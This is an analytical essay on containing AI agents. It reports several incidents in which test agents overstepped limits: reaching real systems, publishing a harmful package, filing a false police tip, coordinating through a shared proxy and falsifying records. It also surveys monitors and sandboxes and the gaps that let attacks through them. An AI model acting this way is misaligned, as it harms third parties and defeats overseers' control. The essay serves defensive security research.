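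The prompt stated that the model was in a simulation with no internet access. Both companies believed this, but a misunderstanding between them had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, a model entered a real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Another model published a harmful package on a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it before the registry's security removed it about an hour later. A third broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

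The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified the three incidents by July 24. The two affected organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the incidents.

Anthropic emphasises that OpenAI's models got out by exploiting an unknown flaw, while its own models used a path that was already open. For oversight, the open path is in some ways worse. OpenAI's agents set off alarms because defeating the checkpoint took considerable effort, whereas Anthropic's agents had nothing to defeat and so set off no alarms at the boundary.

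The same false belief then affected the search for incidents. Anthropic had chosen the 141,006 runs because it thought the model could have obtained internet access in them. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it discovered another set of runs that had been online, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic reports in a later assessment that it then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found no other case as serious. A company that relies on its understanding of its network to decide which logs to read will tend to miss logs from the places where that understanding is wrong.

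The later assessment also revises the explanation. In July Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and were willing to risk harm to complete the task. The open connection was also a mistake, and Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

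Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) admits to "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. The company has since moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and added live monitoring that can block an action.

It has also asked outside partners to follow new rules when they test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection must stay outside the environment. Before every evaluation, partners should verify this and have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also confirm that the task is solvable. In prompts, they should write "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no internet, so that the instruction still applies if the model turns out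 to have access.

The first of these rules resembles the strict sandbox that Ciliberto and colleagues describe. Verification is probably the more valuable addition, because Anthropic's environments were already supposed to be closed, and someone testing the connection from inside could have found that they weren't.

### Internet access by design

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access during a cybersecurity exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI ran the exercise 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the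 other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it concedes that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

The sandbox worked here, and no agent tried to break out of it. AISI knew that no checkpoint covered what its agents did on the internet, and accepted this because it wrongly expected nothing consequential to happen there. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

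The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. The team ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. That compares well with the other cases, but the monitoring wasn't specific to the evaluation, and it flagged the data only because one agent's traffic looked suspicious for other reasons. An agent that sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. AISI is now adding finer network controls to these exercises, requiring staff to justify internet access each time, and building monitoring that can block actions during a run.

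In a number of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, much as in ExploitGym. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. Making sure that tasks are solvable should help, but it wouldn't have prevented all of the misbehavior.

One agent also posted public messages on GitHub, a site where developers share code, inviting other agents on the same exercise to collaborate. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. Agents can therefore still create message boards after a shared package proxy is removed, if they can all write somewhere else.

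### A form that nobody had ruled out

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions on real websites. In the best-known case, which did not involve hacking, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip falsely suggesting that it might have seen someone near the scene.

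The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Whoever wrote the instructions presumably thought of forms as harmless, as most are.

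Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, more than ten weeks later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and called the delay "unacceptable". A complete record had existed from the first day, but nobody looked at the relevant part of it for ten weeks.

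Anthropic attributes most of the actions it disclosed that day to what it calls persistence, in which a model that can't complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. In another case, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step. Anthropic is changing its training in response. It has also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

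### Which of the five failures occurred

The OpenAI incident needs several rows in the table below, because different things went wrong at different times.

| Event | Type of failure | Who noticed first | Time until someone noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: message board in the package proxy | Effect hidden in permitted traffic | An internal team | About two weeks |
| OpenAI: internet access through the proxy | Another service produced the effect | An internal team | Little or none, but the access continued |
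| OpenAI: administrator control of the proxy | Control of the checkpoint | Responders, after an outage | Nine days |
| OpenAI: decision of June 27 to let the run continue | Misjudgement | OpenAI, in hindsight | Weeks |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests with an open connection | Bypass | Anthropic, in a later review | About three to seven months |
| AISI: actions on the open internet | Bypass, through a deliberate choice | AISI's general security monitoring | Three days |
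| Anthropic: false police tip | Misjudgement, in the written rules | Anthropic, in its logs | More than ten weeks |

Some of these labels are debatable. The early notes on OpenAI's message board were in plain text, so they were hidden only in that they passed as ordinary use of the proxy. The police tip could also count as a bypass, since the rules were in the model's instructions and there is no sign that anything checked the form before it was sent.

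The internet access through the proxy is a clear case of the confused deputy problem, with the proxy in the role of Hardy's compiler. A firewall that trusts the proxy has no basis for blocking the connection, because it does come from the proxy.

All five failures occurred within a few months. Three of the organisations' mistakes were an open connection, an outdated judgement about risk and an incomplete list, which had little to do with clever agents. The alarms came from somewhere other than the checkpoint that failed. OpenAI learned about its compromised proxy from an outage, and AISI learned about its agents from a monitor meant for other purposes.

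### "These were tests"

These incidents may be weak evidence about the agents that companies use, because the models in the cybersecurity tests ran without the filters that block hacking requests in commercial products. OpenAI's models also lacked their production instructions and the automatic review of risky actions. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident, using the production software and instructions cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both companies also report that their commercial safeguards would have flagged or blocked much of what happened.

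The objection is a good one against anyone estimating how often agents attack strangers in ordinary work, but it is a much weaker defence of the checkpoints. The developers switched off the other safeguards because they were relying on containment, and Anthropic itself says that such tests are safe only if the environment contains the model. The tests therefore showed how well containment worked alone, which is what anyone relying on a single checkpoint needs to know.

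A hundredfold reduction may not be enough either. If it applied directly to the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face, it would leave about seven. This estimate is crude because the agents encouraged one another, and fewer of them might have achieved nothing. But the attack grew from a technique that one agent found and others copied, so a few agents might also have been enough.

Some of the trouble arose outside hacking tests. The first notes on the message board came from agents doing training tasks such as finding a protein file. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic sells to businesses, sent the police tip during an exercise that didn't instruct it to attack anything. A filter designed to block hacking would be unlikely to stop a polite message in a web form.

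### Controls that don't fail together

OpenAI concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security objective, across prevention, detection and response, so that an attacker would have to defeat all of them at once.

Making safeguards independent of each other is the hard part. Before the incident OpenAI had a sandbox, outbound network controls and a package proxy, but these were not three independent layers. The network controls made an exception for the proxy, so an agent that could misuse the proxy did not need to defeat them. Detection was also exposed. On July 19, less than three hours after the monitoring tool raised its alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool's own sensors. An agent with those credentials might be able to interfere with the system that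 was supposed to report it.

Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of defeating a control, and 20,000 agents try. The odds are invented, but the scale is realistic, since METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. With one control, the chance that at least one agent gets through is about 86%. If each agent has to defeat two independent controls by itself, the chance falls to about 0.02%.

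That second figure assumes that the agents don't help each other. If the first agent to defeat one control can tell the rest how, every later agent only has to defeat the other. When the agents try one after another, the chance that at least one gets past both controls rises to about 59%. A message board can therefore undo most of the benefit of a second control, even when the two controls have no weakness in common.

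The second control becomes useful again if somebody repairs the first or stops the run before the agents get past the second, so the response to an early warning is as important as the number of layers. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face began, OpenAI's responders knew that agents were exchanging messages through the proxy and using it to reach other systems.

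## The case for a checkpoint beneath the agent

Much of an agent's work happens on the machine where it runs and never reaches a gateway or package proxy. A checkpoint can instead be placed beneath the agent, in the operating system or at the edge of a virtual machine. There it can handle the operations that programs carry out, regardless of how the agent describes them in its tool calls.

### Work that no tool call describes

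When an agent writes a script and runs it, its tool calls contain the script and the command but don't list the files the script will open or the servers it will contact. Joos and Pradel limited their coding agent to 40 turns per task, yet their monitor had to decide on an average of 28,167 operations per task, such as opening a file or starting a program.

Local tool servers can hide their effects in the same way. Joos and Pradel tested a defence called Drift, which compares each tool call with a plan made at the start of the task. They hid 255 attacks in tools, scripts and project tests, and Drift stopped none of them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a second language model reviews each command before it runs. Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the attacks in that paper, but missed those hidden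 inside scripts.

The shell is even harder to cover, since one command can start any program. *Ring-0 by Default* describes a test in which three widely used coding agents tried to write a file outside their workspace by several routes. With approvals switched off, only one product's file tool checked where the file would go, and nothing checked the shell. Codex CLI's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt did work in their default settings. Whether an agent faced any boundary therefore depended on the product, its settings and the tool the agent used.

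A command can also finish while a program it started keeps running. The harness then reports an ordinary result, and whatever the program does next produces no further tool call. A file that executes later leaves an even longer gap between the tool call and its effects.

### How Kairos holds an action back

The remedy is to stop depending on the agent's description of its actions. If the whole agent runs inside a virtual machine, a tool call, a shell command and a script that change the same file all reach the machine's edge as a write to that file. A monitor there doesn't need the agent's cooperation. It works with closed-source products, and an update to the agent doesn't open a new route past it.

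Hempel and colleagues built their monitor, Kairos, on this principle. It works as follows.

1. The agent, its tools and every program they start run in a small virtual machine with its own operating system. The machine has three connections to the outside: the project folder, the network, and the terminal through which the user gives the task and receives the answer.
2. When the agent changes a file in the project folder, Kairos stores the change in a separate layer. Programs in the virtual machine find the new version, while the real folder stays as it was.
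3. Network requests go through a proxy that decrypts them. If a request would change something on another server, Kairos can hold it and give the agent a stand-in reply, so that the agent can continue. A request that fetches content needs a decision before it leaves, because the agent has to have the real answer.
4. Kairos applies a written policy to each file change or request. It refuses anything that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that steer it, such as an address or a recipient, come from a source the operator trusts, and if the data may go to that destination. It defers everything else.
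5. After a deferral the agent keeps working, and Kairos holds what follows together with the deferred action. Before any of it becomes irreversible, and at the latest when the task ends, a second language model or a person reviews the case and decides whether to release or refuse it. This reviewer can't overturn a refusal that came from a rule.
6. Kairos then applies the held changes or discards them, and tells the agent what it refused.

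A monitor that can only allow or deny an action has to decide on the evidence available when the action arrives, but Kairos can wait for more. With the planted hook, the script that runs at each commit, Kairos defers the write and the agent keeps working. When the agent commits, the hook runs inside the virtual machine and tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks that request, and the attempt gives the reviewer good reason to discard the hook.

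Waiting helps only if the evidence appears before the task ends. If the agent never commits, the reviewer has to judge a hook without seeing it run. The same is true of code that only a build server will run, because the build happens outside the virtual machine and after the decision.

### What the tests of Kairos measured

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. With GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the reviewer, Kairos cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of the ordinary tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. The researchers ran each configuration once, so the small gain probably means only that Kairos did no visible harm.

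The policy released 83% of the actions in ordinary tasks by itself, and the reviewer released all but one of the rest. On another benchmark, an attacker that could rewrite its instructions over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% with no defence. That attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, so one that knew how the reviewer decides might do better.

The tests behind these figures did not involve a real boundary. AgentDojo's tools are simulated objects in the computer's memory, so nothing crosses the edge of a virtual machine. Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos through an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event, and the policy specified which argument of each tool held the destination. A monitor at a real boundary would receive file operations and web requests instead. The results are good evidence for the policy and the reviewer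 when they have information about which tool the agent is using, but weaker evidence of how well they would work with less information. Hempel and colleagues call for a benchmark whose actions have real effects on a system.

In measurements on the real system, the boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request, which is negligible beside the time a model takes to reply. The reviewer added more overhead, increasing the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) by 17.7% in ordinary tasks.

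Deferral reduced usefulness more in open-ended tasks, where later steps build on earlier ones. On a benchmark of such tasks, the agent under attack completed 37.1% of its work with Kairos, while the benchmark's paper had reported 55.5% for an undefended agent. Tasks that had to continue past one held action kept 90% of their usefulness, and those that had to continue past two or more kept 62%. That is a concern for long jobs, which give an agent more occasions to build on an action that hasn't happened yet.

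### Ruling on each system call

AgentBouncer, which Joos and Pradel published in November 2026, works inside the agent's operating system. To open a file, start another program or connect to a server, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel pauses these calls until AgentBouncer allows or denies them. If AgentBouncer denies a call, that call fails as if the program lacked permission, and the rest of the tool can keep running. A proxy handles web requests separately, because a system call contains only a numerical address, not the contents of the request.

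Checking every call with a language model would be impractical. Joos and Pradel estimate that it would take 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task. AgentBouncer instead settles about 97% of the calls with a list of 60 standing permissions and reuses earlier decisions for nearly all the others. That leaves an average of 7.8 calls per task for the model, which receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason, and assesses whether the operation is necessary and whether it is safe. AgentBouncer denies anything the model classifies as unsafe. The less necessary an operation looks, the higher the model's confidence in its safety must be.

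With AgentBouncer, 36 of the 340 attacks succeeded (10.59%), compared with 99.41% for an unsupervised agent. The agent solved 72.94% of its ordinary tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it, but the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60, an increase of 79%.

The timing of the check made a large difference. AgentSentinel, an earlier defence, also follows what happens inside a tool, but it reviews events after they occur and then kills the program responsible. It let 33.82% of the attacks succeed. In 24 cases the whole attack took effect even though AgentSentinel killed the program, and in 37 others part of it did. Killing a program afterwards, however quickly, can't undo an action such as sending out a password.

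Most of AgentBouncer's own misses were failures of judgement. The operations passed through the monitor but didn't look harmful by themselves. One example is a program reading a file that may or may not be sensitive. Files that execute later were also a problem. Five of the 20 attacks that wrote harmful code into a shell's start-up file succeeded, because the model was shown which file the program was changing but not what it was writing. Joos and Pradel suggest showing the model the content, which seems an obvious improvement.

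Another two of the 36 got through because an earlier permission covered too much. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 warning about remembered decisions applies here. But an operator can only narrow remembered decisions, not give them up, because without them the model would have far more calls to judge.

### Strict rules and useful work

Both papers also tested a strict version that refuses whatever the written rules don't permit. The table shows why hardly anyone would want to use it. The two systems' percentages aren't comparable because they come from different tasks, attacks and models.

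| System | Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kairos | No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Kairos | Strict policy | Little different from the full system | 42.7% |
| Kairos | Deferral and a reviewer | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentBouncer | No defence | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentBouncer | Standing permissions only | 0% | 8.24% |
| AgentBouncer | Permissions and a model | 10.59% | 72.94% |

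Hempel and colleagues score security and usefulness together by multiplying the share of ordinary tasks completed by the share of attacks that fail. An undefended agent scores 0.827 × 0.530, or 43.8%, and Kairos scores 0.851 × 0.973, or 82.8%. If the strict version let through the same 2.7% of attacks, it would score 0.427 × 0.973, or about 41.5%, which is lower than the undefended agent's score. A bank would reasonably give a successful attack more weight than an unfinished task. But a developer whose agent fails at more than half its work has a strong reason to switch the monitor off, which would leave the agent without that protection.

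AgentBouncer's 8.24% is an extreme case, because its standing permissions didn't allow the agent to write to the project it was supposed to repair. The same permissions covered every task and fit none of them well. A company whose agent does the same narrow job every day could write a tighter list that still permits the job, and might not need a model to make decisions. Such a list is harder to write for an agent that does whatever a developer asks next.

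For those agents, someone or something has to exercise judgement, and attackers can target that reviewer. The Kairos reviewer reads the attacker's text as part of the evidence. The adaptive attacks that still succeeded targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document. They worked because the reviewer treated the document's instructions as the user's own. AgentBouncer withholds tool output from its model, which makes the model harder to influence but leaves it with less evidence. A reviewer needs evidence to catch a subtle attack, and in these cases the attacker wrote much of it.

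Relaxing a strict boundary can also remove its protection. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) ran a small study of a single model in a sandbox with no network access. No attack did any harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another, because some tasks required it to upload a report. They then let a program outside the sandbox send requests to an approved service on the agent's behalf. The uploads worked again, but planted secrets also reached the service. They write that "destination authorization is not payload authorization." The Kairos policy checks both the destination and the payload, though it recognises sensitive data only when the text matches something it has recorded.

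### Operations without their purpose

Singh and Srinivasa compare a guard on an agent's tool calls with a checkpoint lower down, in the sandbox. When the agent asks to read a file, the guard receives the path as the agent wrote it, while the sandbox deals with the file that the path leads to. When the agent sends a web request, the guard can read the message, but the sandbox receives only the destination. The sandbox therefore gives a reviewer better information about where an action leads, but less about its purpose.

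*AgentSight* (2025) calls this a semantic gap between an agent's intent and its low-level actions. Deleting a hundred files looks the same to the operating system whether the user asked for a clean-up or an attacker ordered the deletion. The Kairos policy can also express fewer rules at a real boundary than with tool names, because it has only a path or a destination and the values involved. The reviewer has to work out the rest from the task and the order of events.

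A record of earlier actions can supply part of the missing meaning. Sistla and colleagues designed their monitor, Tether, to run each command on a temporary copy of the files, record its system calls and then keep or discard the result. It also labels each file and carries the label along when data moves. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into it, and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, so a monitor that judged each command separately could not tell them apart. Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the report now contains confidential data.

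Tether produces some false positives because it treats any program that reads one file and then writes another as having passed data between them, even if it didn't. A search through a whole disk therefore counts as reading every secret on it. Across two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks it could follow and stopped or delayed 4.7% of ordinary runs.

Tether was not able to follow every run. Sistla and colleagues left out runs that depended on background processes or databases, because Tether can't trace what happens inside them. Tether can detect when these are in use, so the researchers propose blocking them for now, which would rule out much normal server work. They also found that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other depended on the meaning of what the agent wrote. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit a program can quietly make it worse without breaking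 any rule about where data may go.

*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes joining the two levels to combine the better information of one with the enforcement of the other. A first check uses the agent's purpose, its identity and the sources of its information to produce a list of permitted operations. The kernel then enforces that list on the tool and every program the tool starts. This would stop a patch-checking tool from deleting a system file, since deletion wouldn't be on the list. It wouldn't help if the first check got the purpose wrong, or if the tool needed the harmful operation for its work.

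### What Kairos takes for granted

Hempel and colleagues state three guarantees about their boundary: every effect that crosses it passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before it is released, and nobody outside observes an effect that was refused. These guarantees hold even if the agent is hostile and the reviewer is useless. They assume that the virtual machine has no other channels, that the host computer and the monitor are sound, and that the model's provider isn't working with the attacker. They don't cover escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels, or harm done by the text of the agent's answer.

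Whether the assumption about channels holds depends on how the operator uses the virtual machine. Kairos checks changes to the project folder but not to the machine's disk, which holds the agent's tools and credentials. That is reasonable if the operator deletes the machine after each task. If the machine stays in use, a program planted on its disk can affect the next task without having crossed the boundary. Anything the program then sends or writes outside the machine still has to pass the monitor, but the evidence of where the program came from may be gone.

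In July 2026 an agent at OpenAI broke out of its sandbox into the surrounding virtual machine. That counts somewhat in favour of Kairos, which sits at the outer edge of the virtual machine and would still have received the agent's next request. AgentBouncer is more exposed to such an escape because it relies on the same kernel as the agent's programs. NVIDIA's Sentry is further removed from the agent than Kairos, since it runs its checks on a separate processor.

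The same incident shows the limits of a sound boundary. Kairos would also have received the requests that the agent then sent through the package proxy. But an operator who wanted software installation to work would presumably have listed the proxy as trusted, and a note to other agents with no sensitive data in it would then probably have met the conditions for release. A better policy, or no shared proxy, would have done more to prevent the message board than a lower checkpoint.

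The connection to the model is a deliberate exception. Kairos decrypts and logs this traffic but always lets it through, because the agent can't work without it. The provider therefore receives anything the agent reads and includes in its record. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that the people involved have to decide whether the provider is an intended recipient of that information. If the provider also ran tools for the model on its own servers, their effects would begin outside the boundary. An operator can avoid relying on an outside provider by running the model inside the virtual machine, but the model must be small enough to fit there.

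The monitor's decisions also depend on an assumption about the agent. Kairos traces data by comparing text, so Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't deliberately rewrite values to hide their origin. That assumption suits an agent following planted instructions but is less safe for one pursuing its own aim, and METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their own records. Against such an agent, Kairos still guarantees that everything passes through the monitor, but not that the monitor will release only the right things.

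### Showing that nothing goes around the monitor

A company that installs such a monitor needs evidence about its own machines, which the design alone can't supply. Son's audit of Governed MCP, the tool gateway in the kernel of an experimental operating system, is a useful model because it narrowed the original claim so much. Son wrote a test program that lists every documented way for an agent to reach the system. It found 18 functions available to sandboxed programs, 20 registered tools and 21 system calls, for a total of 59 paths. The program also ran a trial request for each tool through the full set of checks and confirmed that the gateway would refuse a dangerous request.

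Every tool had a check, and so did every sandbox function that could change anything. The six unchecked paths were system calls that store data, fetch it, and send and receive messages. OpenAI's agents used these abilities to build a message board, so reporting only that 43 of the 49 relevant paths were checked would understate the risk. Son names all six unchecked paths and plans to add checks, which is more useful to a buyer than a percentage.

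Son acknowledges that the audit covers only the documented paths and assumes that the software confining the agent's programs has no flaws. The audit also does not show that the gateway blocks the right requests. On a set of 101 requests that Son wrote, the gateway missed 7 of the 37 dangerous ones and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones.

An inventory should therefore be paired with escape attempts. A tester inside the agent's environment should try to make a direct network connection, write outside the permitted folders and leave a program running, then check that each attempt either fails or appears in the monitor's record. *Stop Means Stop* reports such a test of its gate, SoundGate, in which a direct connection failed and a checked one went through. That test covers network traffic but not files shared with other programs or messages between programs on the same machine, so those need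 separate tests.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether more systematically. They generated sequences of file operations with known correct results, carried out each step by a randomly chosen technique, and compared Tether's record with what had happened. They also had another model try to defeat the monitor. Together, these tests exposed gaps in the tracing, and over three versions of Tether the attacker's success rate fell from 40% to zero.

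The attacker had no successes in up to 150 rounds. If all 150 ran and were independent, that would rule out a true success rate above about 2% with 95% confidence, since 0.98^150 is about 0.05. But the rounds covered only ten tasks, and the test discarded actions that Tether doesn't claim to handle. The result therefore supports the repairs but provides little evidence about techniques nobody thought to include.

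The most convincing evidence would come from records that the monitor doesn't produce. Singh and Srinivasa judged their experiments by the files left on disk and the messages that arrived at the receiving server, ignoring the defences' own logs. A company can do the same by taking a week of changes from its code repository, cloud account and payment provider, picking out those made with an agent's credentials, and looking for the matching decisions in the monitor's log. Any change without a matching decision points to a path around the monitor. This works only for services that keep good records and can distinguish the agent from its user, and it finds a gap only after somebody has used it.

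Tests cannot settle every condition. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest sorting the rest by what supports each one: a proof, a named party who takes responsibility, a measure that reduces the risk, or a decision to accept it. In a Kairos deployment, a proof might show that the decision program never releases what a rule forbids. The cloud company could take responsibility for the virtual machine's isolation, regular escape tests would reduce the remaining risk, and the data's owner would have to accept that the model's provider receives the data.

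The company has to repeat this work when the agent's surroundings change, such as when someone adds a shared folder or permits a new service, or when a permitted service gains a feature. For example, an operator who approves a package server for downloads should check again if it starts accepting uploads. A new version of the agent shouldn't matter much, because the boundary doesn't depend on how the agent works.

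## How network security moved from perimeters to zero trust

A boundary around an agent's virtual machine is a small version of perimeter security, which companies have long used to defend whole networks. Perimeter security inspects traffic at the edge and largely trusts whatever is inside. Many security engineers now favour zero trust, a design in which systems authorise each request on its own merits, wherever it comes from. People who want zero trust for agents often base their argument on this history, so this section examines what network engineers gave up and what they kept.

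### One guarded entrance

For two years in the late 1980s, AT&T's only official link to the internet was a computer named arpa. It carried mail and a few other services, but outsiders couldn't use it to connect freely to the machines inside. *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (Cheswick, 1990) explains why AT&T wanted such a gateway: many of the company's workstations were poorly maintained, and a sweep of 1,300 machines at Bell Labs, its research arm, found known security holes in more than 300. At that rate, a stranger who could test ten machines at random would have about a 93% chance of finding a weak one. It was much easier for AT&T to guard one gateway than to repair hundreds of machines.

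Engineers came to call this kind of gateway a firewall. In *A Network Firewall*, Ranum (1992) considered it unacceptable to connect a company's private network to the internet without one. The arrangement suited its time. Bellovin recalls in a later lecture, *Firewalls*, that in the mid-1990s laptops were rare and companies had few if any links to each other over the internet.

Cheswick already knew the weakness of this design, which he described as "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center." The gateway did not fix the machines behind it, and employees could still bring in infected programs.

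AT&T's shell also had a hole, a second link to the outside that was unguarded. In 1988 a self-spreading program known as the Internet worm infected computers across the network but didn't get into AT&T. That was partly good design, since arpa ran neither of the two programs the worm exploited. Cheswick admits that AT&T was also lucky. Few machines at the other end of the unguarded link had it on record, and their owners shut them down before the worm could cross. He compares guarding one entrance while such links exist to locking the front door of a house that has no back wall.

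AT&T's next gateway used two machines. The outer one faced the internet, and Cheswick assumed that an intruder might take full control of it. It stored nothing secret and could connect to only one internal machine, which offered it three services. This was a sensible way to handle a compromised checkpoint, but it did nothing about traffic that bypassed the gateway, so AT&T also had to keep watching for new links.

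### Why one entrance stopped working

By the end of the 1990s, Bellovin thought that the internet's growth had undermined the firewall's basic assumption that everyone inside it is trustworthy and anyone outside may be an enemy. *Distributed Firewalls* (Bellovin, 1999) and *Implementing a Distributed Firewall* (Ioannidis, Keromytis and colleagues, 2000) describe five main pressures on the firewall.

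Insiders were the most basic problem. A firewall can only filter traffic that passes through it, so it can't stop an attacker who controls one inside machine from attacking the others. Firewalls also usually lacked the keys to read encrypted traffic that did pass through them. Employees working from home connected their computers to both the company network and the open internet. The company could protect these computers by routing all their traffic through the office and back out, but that was slow, and it stopped working whenever the employee disconnected.

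Networks also kept gaining entry points. Large networks had several official ones for speed and reliability, and anyone could add an unofficial one with a modem or a wireless link. Finally, Ioannidis and colleagues expected traffic and protocol complexity to grow faster than firewalls could handle.

Bellovin proposed keeping one central policy but enforcing it on every machine. An administrator would write the rules and distribute them with the software that already delivered updates. Each machine would then check incoming connections against the rules and the sender's cryptographic certificate, instead of relying on which side of the firewall the sender was on.

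For example, behind a conventional firewall, only a few designated machines can receive mail from outside, but any inside machine can connect to any other machine's mail program. In Bellovin's design, the other machines accept mail connections only from the company's mail gateway, which proves its identity with its certificate. An attacker who takes over a desktop computer therefore can't use it to exploit a flaw in a colleague's mail program. The receiving machine also has information that a firewall has to infer, such as whether an incoming packet answers a request the machine sent earlier.

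Bellovin wanted to keep firewalls. In 1998, 9 of the 13 advisories from CERT, a centre that issues security warnings, concerned buffer overflows, which are programming errors that encryption doesn't prevent. A firewall at least keeps strangers away from the faulty program. Ioannidis and colleagues add that a firewall gives administrators one place to respond quickly when somebody discovers a new flaw.

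The obvious objection to the new design was that users might change the rules on their own machines. Bellovin replied that an uncooperative insider could get past a conventional firewall anyway, and suggested a tamper-resistant network card for companies that needed stricter enforcement. NVIDIA's Sentry, announced 27 years later, uses much the same idea.

### From de-perimeterisation to zero trust

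In the 2000s the Jericho Forum, an industry group, campaigned for what it called de-perimeterisation. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) reports that the concept was inspired by ink-stained cash from a booby-trapped canister. The ink makes stolen notes harder to spend even after they have left the protection of a vault. In its "commandments" of May 2007, the forum likewise called for systems and data that could protect themselves, but it accepted that boundary firewalls might continue to provide basic protection.

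In October 2013, Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced that the forum was closing because it had achieved its aim. Their evidence was mostly that the whole industry now understood and used the idea, but this does not show that companies had rebuilt their networks around it.

By then the idea had a more memorable name, zero trust, which ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025) traces to a report by Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester. In *No More Chewy Centers*, Kindervag (2010) reused Cheswick's image and argued that security staff should stop dividing networks into trusted and untrusted parts. He recommended that they secure access to every resource regardless of location, give people only the access their jobs require, and inspect and log all traffic.

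Kindervag's main example is Philip Cummings, who worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus. Cummings had access to the bureaus' client passwords and sold credit reports to a criminal group for $60 each. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop programmed to download the reports kept the scheme going until 2002. The thieves took about 30,000 identities and caused at least $2.7 million in direct losses. The bureaus never noticed the fraud, which a customer, Ford Motor Credit, discovered from its bills and consumers' complaints.

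The case shows the harm an insider can do, but a firewall was only part of the problem. Checking every request would have helped only if somebody had cancelled the passwords or noticed the unusual downloads.

### Google's BeyondCorp

Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that attackers had stolen intellectual property from Google and had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Google had detected the attack in mid-December 2009. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, said that Google had been building high walls but that anyone who got past them had wide access inside. In Walker's account, the attack led Google to create BeyondCorp, its version of zero trust.

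*How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) gives more everyday reasons and doesn't mention the attack. By 2011 many employees were working outside the office and had to use a virtual private network, an encrypted connection that places a remote computer inside the company's network. This was awkward, especially on phones. Some contractors worked inside the office but needed only a few services, some of Google's own services had moved to outside clouds, and people regularly brought compromised laptops inside the perimeter. The attack may have made the project urgent, but convenience probably helped sustain it through the several years it took to put even the basics in place.

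*BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) describes Google's goal of removing its privileged internal network and moving its applications to the internet. Access to services would depend on what Google knew about the user and the device, not on which network the user connected from. Google's systems would authenticate and authorise every request, not just the first. This last rule is essentially the principle of complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975.

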